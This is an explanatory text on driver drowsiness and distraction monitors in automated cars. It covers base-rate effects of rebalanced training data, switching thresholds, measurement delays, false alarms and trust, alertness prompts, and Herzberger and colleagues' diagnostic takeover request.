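Monitors are commonly trained on rebalanced data, which makes this worse. In *The detection of drowsiness using a driver monitoring system*, Schwarz and colleagues (2019) had 20 people drive a simulator for about four hours between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. An observer rated their drowsiness about every ten minutes, and the team trained software to predict the ratings from camera and vehicle data. Some ratings were much rarer than others, so the team rebalanced the training data by adding examples of the rare ones and removing some of the common ones. This can help software recognize rare states,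 but it also makes them look more common than they are.

In balanced data, with the driver fit for 500 minutes and unfit for 500, the monitor in the worked example would flag 25 of the fit minutes and 450 of the unfit ones, so 95% of its alarms would be right. On the road, with the driver unfit for 20 minutes in 1,000, 27% would be right. A car that used the 95% figure would take over in all three situations in the table, when it should do so in only one.

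This was acceptable in the study, because Schwarz and colleagues wanted only to sort drivers into classes. Anyone who uses such software to choose a level of automation has to adjust its output for realistic base rates and then check the result on new drivers. Schwarz and colleagues held back data from only two drivers for their final test, far too few to check calibration.

Published results rarely help with turning an uncertain reading of the driver into a decision. None of the performance measures that Wu and colleagues compared in their review shows whether a model's probabilities are calibrated or gives the false-alarm rate directly.

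### Delays and separate thresholds

Readings fluctuate even when the driver's state doesn't change. Suppose the threshold for taking over is 30% and five readings in a row are 28%, 33%, 27%, 31% and 26%. A car that acted on each reading would take over and hand back control twice.

One remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row before acting. If the monitor's errors were independent, this would cut the false alarms in the worked example from 49 to between two and three, and 87% of the remaining alarms would be right. But sensitivity would fall from 90% to 81%, and the car would act a minute later, after another 1.7 km at 100 km/h. The errors also usually aren't independent, since glasses can make a camera misread the driver for minutes at a time.

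Another remedy is to use separate thresholds for switching on and off. The cost rule can be extended to show why. Let S be the cost of the change itself, such as the disruption to the driver, and let C_false now cover only the cost of having the automation on when the driver doesn't need it. The car should then

- switch on when p > (C_false + S) ÷ (C_false + C_miss)
- switch off when p < (C_false − S) ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

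With a C_false of 2, a C_miss of 8 and an S of 1, the automation switches on when the probability rises above 30% and off when it falls below 10%. Given the five readings above, it would take over at 33% and stay in control. The gaze experiment's limits of 1.5 and 4.5 seconds served the same purpose, but used time instead of probability.

S moves both thresholds away from 20%, so the system takes longer to help a driver who is getting drowsy and longer to return the steering to one who has recovered. The delay in helping is more dangerous if a crash could happen within seconds. The delay in returning the steering matters most when the automation is about to reach its limits, because it uses up time the driver needs to prepare.

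Measurement also adds delay. Schwarz and colleagues used 180 seconds of data for each estimate, and a car at 100 km/h travels 5 km in that time. The AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers' Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* reports that models predicted takeover performance best from 9 to 14 seconds of earlier data, with a peak at 11 seconds, in which a car at the same speed travels about 300 meters.

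Acting sooner brings back the false alarms. Jones's MIT thesis, *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes this trade-off for collision warnings. An earlier warning gives the driver more time to avoid the hazard but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor may be wrong or the hazard may disappear by itself.

### Changing the level changes the readings

When the car changes the level of automation, the driver behaves differently, and the signals the monitor relies on change too. Steering is no longer a sign of drowsiness once lane centering is on, and in Halin's experiment cruise control could mask the signs of distraction. A monitor that works well in manual driving may therefore fail as soon as the car acts on its reading.

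Camera-based blink detection has this problem too. *Eye blink detection for different driver states in conditionally automated driving* (Schmidt, Laarousi and colleagues, 2017) compared long, monotonous simulator drives with and without Level 3 automation. The software detected up to 94% of blinks in alert drivers who were driving manually. Detection was at least 2% lower in drowsy drivers and at least 9% lower with automation. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The drowsy blink and self-driving vehicles*, the rates under automation were roughly 70% to 80% for alert drivers and 60% to 70% for drowsy ones.

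Automation may not explain the whole drop, because the manual and automated drives involved different people, with average ages of 34 and 44, in different simulators. Still, drivers who don't have to watch the road can look down or rest their eyes, so their eyes probably behave differently than in manual driving.

Suppose the drowsiness monitor in the worked example has a sensitivity of 90% in manual driving but only 65% when the automation is on. If a drowsy driver gets three more readings, and misses are random, the chance of at least one "fit" reading rises from 27% to 73%. If the driver is drowsy, a car that hands back the steering after a single "fit" reading would usually do so within three minutes.

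The opposite error can also occur when a driver relaxes because the car is steering. The driver may look less fit than before, so the car keeps control, the driver relaxes further, and the car never hands back the steering. Developers therefore need to test a monitor at every level the car can choose and during changes between levels. Recordings of manual driving can't replace a test in which the monitor controls the level.

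Acting on an alarm also makes it harder to find out whether the alarm was right. If the car takes over and stays in its lane, nobody can observe whether the driver would have drifted out of it. Data from ordinary use will then contain few cases where the car does not act on a high reading, and those cases are needed to estimate C_miss.

### False alarms and trust

Drivers can get used to false alarms and stop responding to them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls this the cry-wolf effect and cites Sorkin and Woods, whose 1985 analysis showed that a person with an automated alarm may do better than a person alone only if false alarms are fairly rare. When the hazard is rare, keeping misses low increases the number of false alarms.

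This evidence comes from warnings. Drivers can't ignore a change of level the way they can ignore a warning, but they can switch the system off or stop buying it. Suppose a sensitive system catches 90% of unfit minutes but is so annoying that half of drivers turn it off. If unfit drivers are as likely as others to turn it off, it catches only 45% overall. A system that caught 60% and that everyone left on would protect more people.

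C_false should therefore include both the momentary annoyance and the loss of future protection. This raises the threshold for obvious interventions more than for ones drivers barely notice, such as slightly earlier emergency braking.

### Asking the driver

When the reading is uncertain, the car can ask the driver to respond before it changes the level of automation. Schmidt and colleagues' automated car asked at fixed intervals, much like the alertness checks in trains. Drivers had five seconds to confirm that they were alert. The car asked half of them every 30 seconds (120 times an hour) and the others every three minutes (20 times an hour). With the monitor in the worked example, a car that asked only after an alarm would do so about four times an hour.

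Suppose 95% of fit drivers answer in time, but only 40% of unfit ones do. The 67 alarms then divide like this:

| | Unfit | Fit | Probability of being unfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 10.8 | 2.5 | 82% |
| Answer | 7.2 | 46.5 | 13% |

Asking the driver a question takes five seconds and changes a 27% probability to either 82% or 13%, depending on the answer. In the roadwork example, where the threshold is 40%, this separates the drivers who need help from most of those who don't. On the well-marked highway, where the threshold is 5%, the car should take over whatever the driver answers. Waiting for the answer there would only cause a delay, although the question might help wake the driver.

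A driver who answers may still be unfit. In this example, seven of the 18 unfit drivers the monitor flagged answered, and people may learn to press a button without looking up. A better question, such as which lane is closed ahead, would require them to look at the road. Answering it would take longer, so it suits situations in which the car can safely keep driving while it waits.

### Confidence horizons and the diagnostic takeover request

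The car can also plan for uncertainty in advance. In *Confidence Horizon for a Dynamic Balance Between Drivers and Vehicle Automation*, Herzberger, Usai and Flemisch (2022) propose a mediator in the car's software that divides control between driver and automation according to its confidence in each one's abilities. Like MEDIATOR's decision logic, it compares how long the automation can keep driving safely with how soon the driver could take over.

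If the automation can manage for another 12 seconds and the driver could be ready in 8, the safety buffer is 4 seconds. If the driver needs 15, there is a 3-second gap in which neither the automation nor the driver can drive, so the car should start a minimum risk maneuver, such as braking to a stop. The buffer also has to cover prediction errors. If the driver could easily need 13 seconds instead of the predicted 8, a 4-second buffer isn't enough.

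Nobody can yet predict the driver's side of this reliably. Herzberger and colleagues therefore developed the diagnostic takeover request, which uses the driver's first reaction to the request as the test:

1. The car issues a takeover request while it is still driving.
2. A camera records where the driver looks first, for example at the center screen, then the instruments, then the road.
3. Software compares this sequence with recordings from earlier drivers whose takeovers went well or badly.
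4. If the sequence resembles those before bad takeovers, the car gives a second warning or begins a minimum risk maneuver without waiting any longer.

Two simulator studies, with 50 and 38 people, tested the idea. After 15 minutes of Level 2 driving at 130 km/h, a broken-down car blocked the lane ahead, and fast traffic filled the lane to the left. About half the participants had been playing Tetris on a tablet. Of the 88 takeovers, 41 were unsafe, including 30 of the 46 by Tetris players. Takeovers went wrong most often when the driver's gaze started at the center screen.

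Some gaze sequences came mostly before unsafe takeovers, but many of them were shared by very few people. Herzberger and colleagues highlighted a sequence if it appeared at least twice and more than half of the takeovers that followed it were unsafe. Because 41 of the 88 takeovers were unsafe, two people who shared a sequence would have about a 22% chance of both having unsafe takeovers even if gaze were unrelated to the outcome. With so many possible sequences, some would look like warning signs by chance.

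In a later simulator study, 20 people each tried one of three designs. The first gave a takeover request and switched off at once, the second added emergency braking if the driver didn't respond, and the third adapted its warnings and braking to the driver's reaction. At an intersection, the adaptive design led to more successful takeovers than the simplest one, but on a highway it led to fewer. Both results are uncertain because only six or seven people tried each design.

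The same study suggests that gaze alone is not enough. Looking at the road and gripping the wheel together distinguished successful from unsuccessful takeovers in 82% of cases, though the researchers found this pattern in the same data they used to assess it. Halin and colleagues note that the method so far only gains reaction time during critical transitions. It can't yet choose the level of automation for the rest of a trip.

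Base rates limit the method too. The first two studies were designed so that about half of drivers would fail. If only 20 of every 1,000 real takeovers went wrong, a test that was right 82% of the time for both good and bad takeovers would catch 16 of the bad ones and wrongly flag 176 good ones. An emergency stop after each of the 192 alarms would be hard to justify, but a second, louder warning would inconvenience drivers very little.
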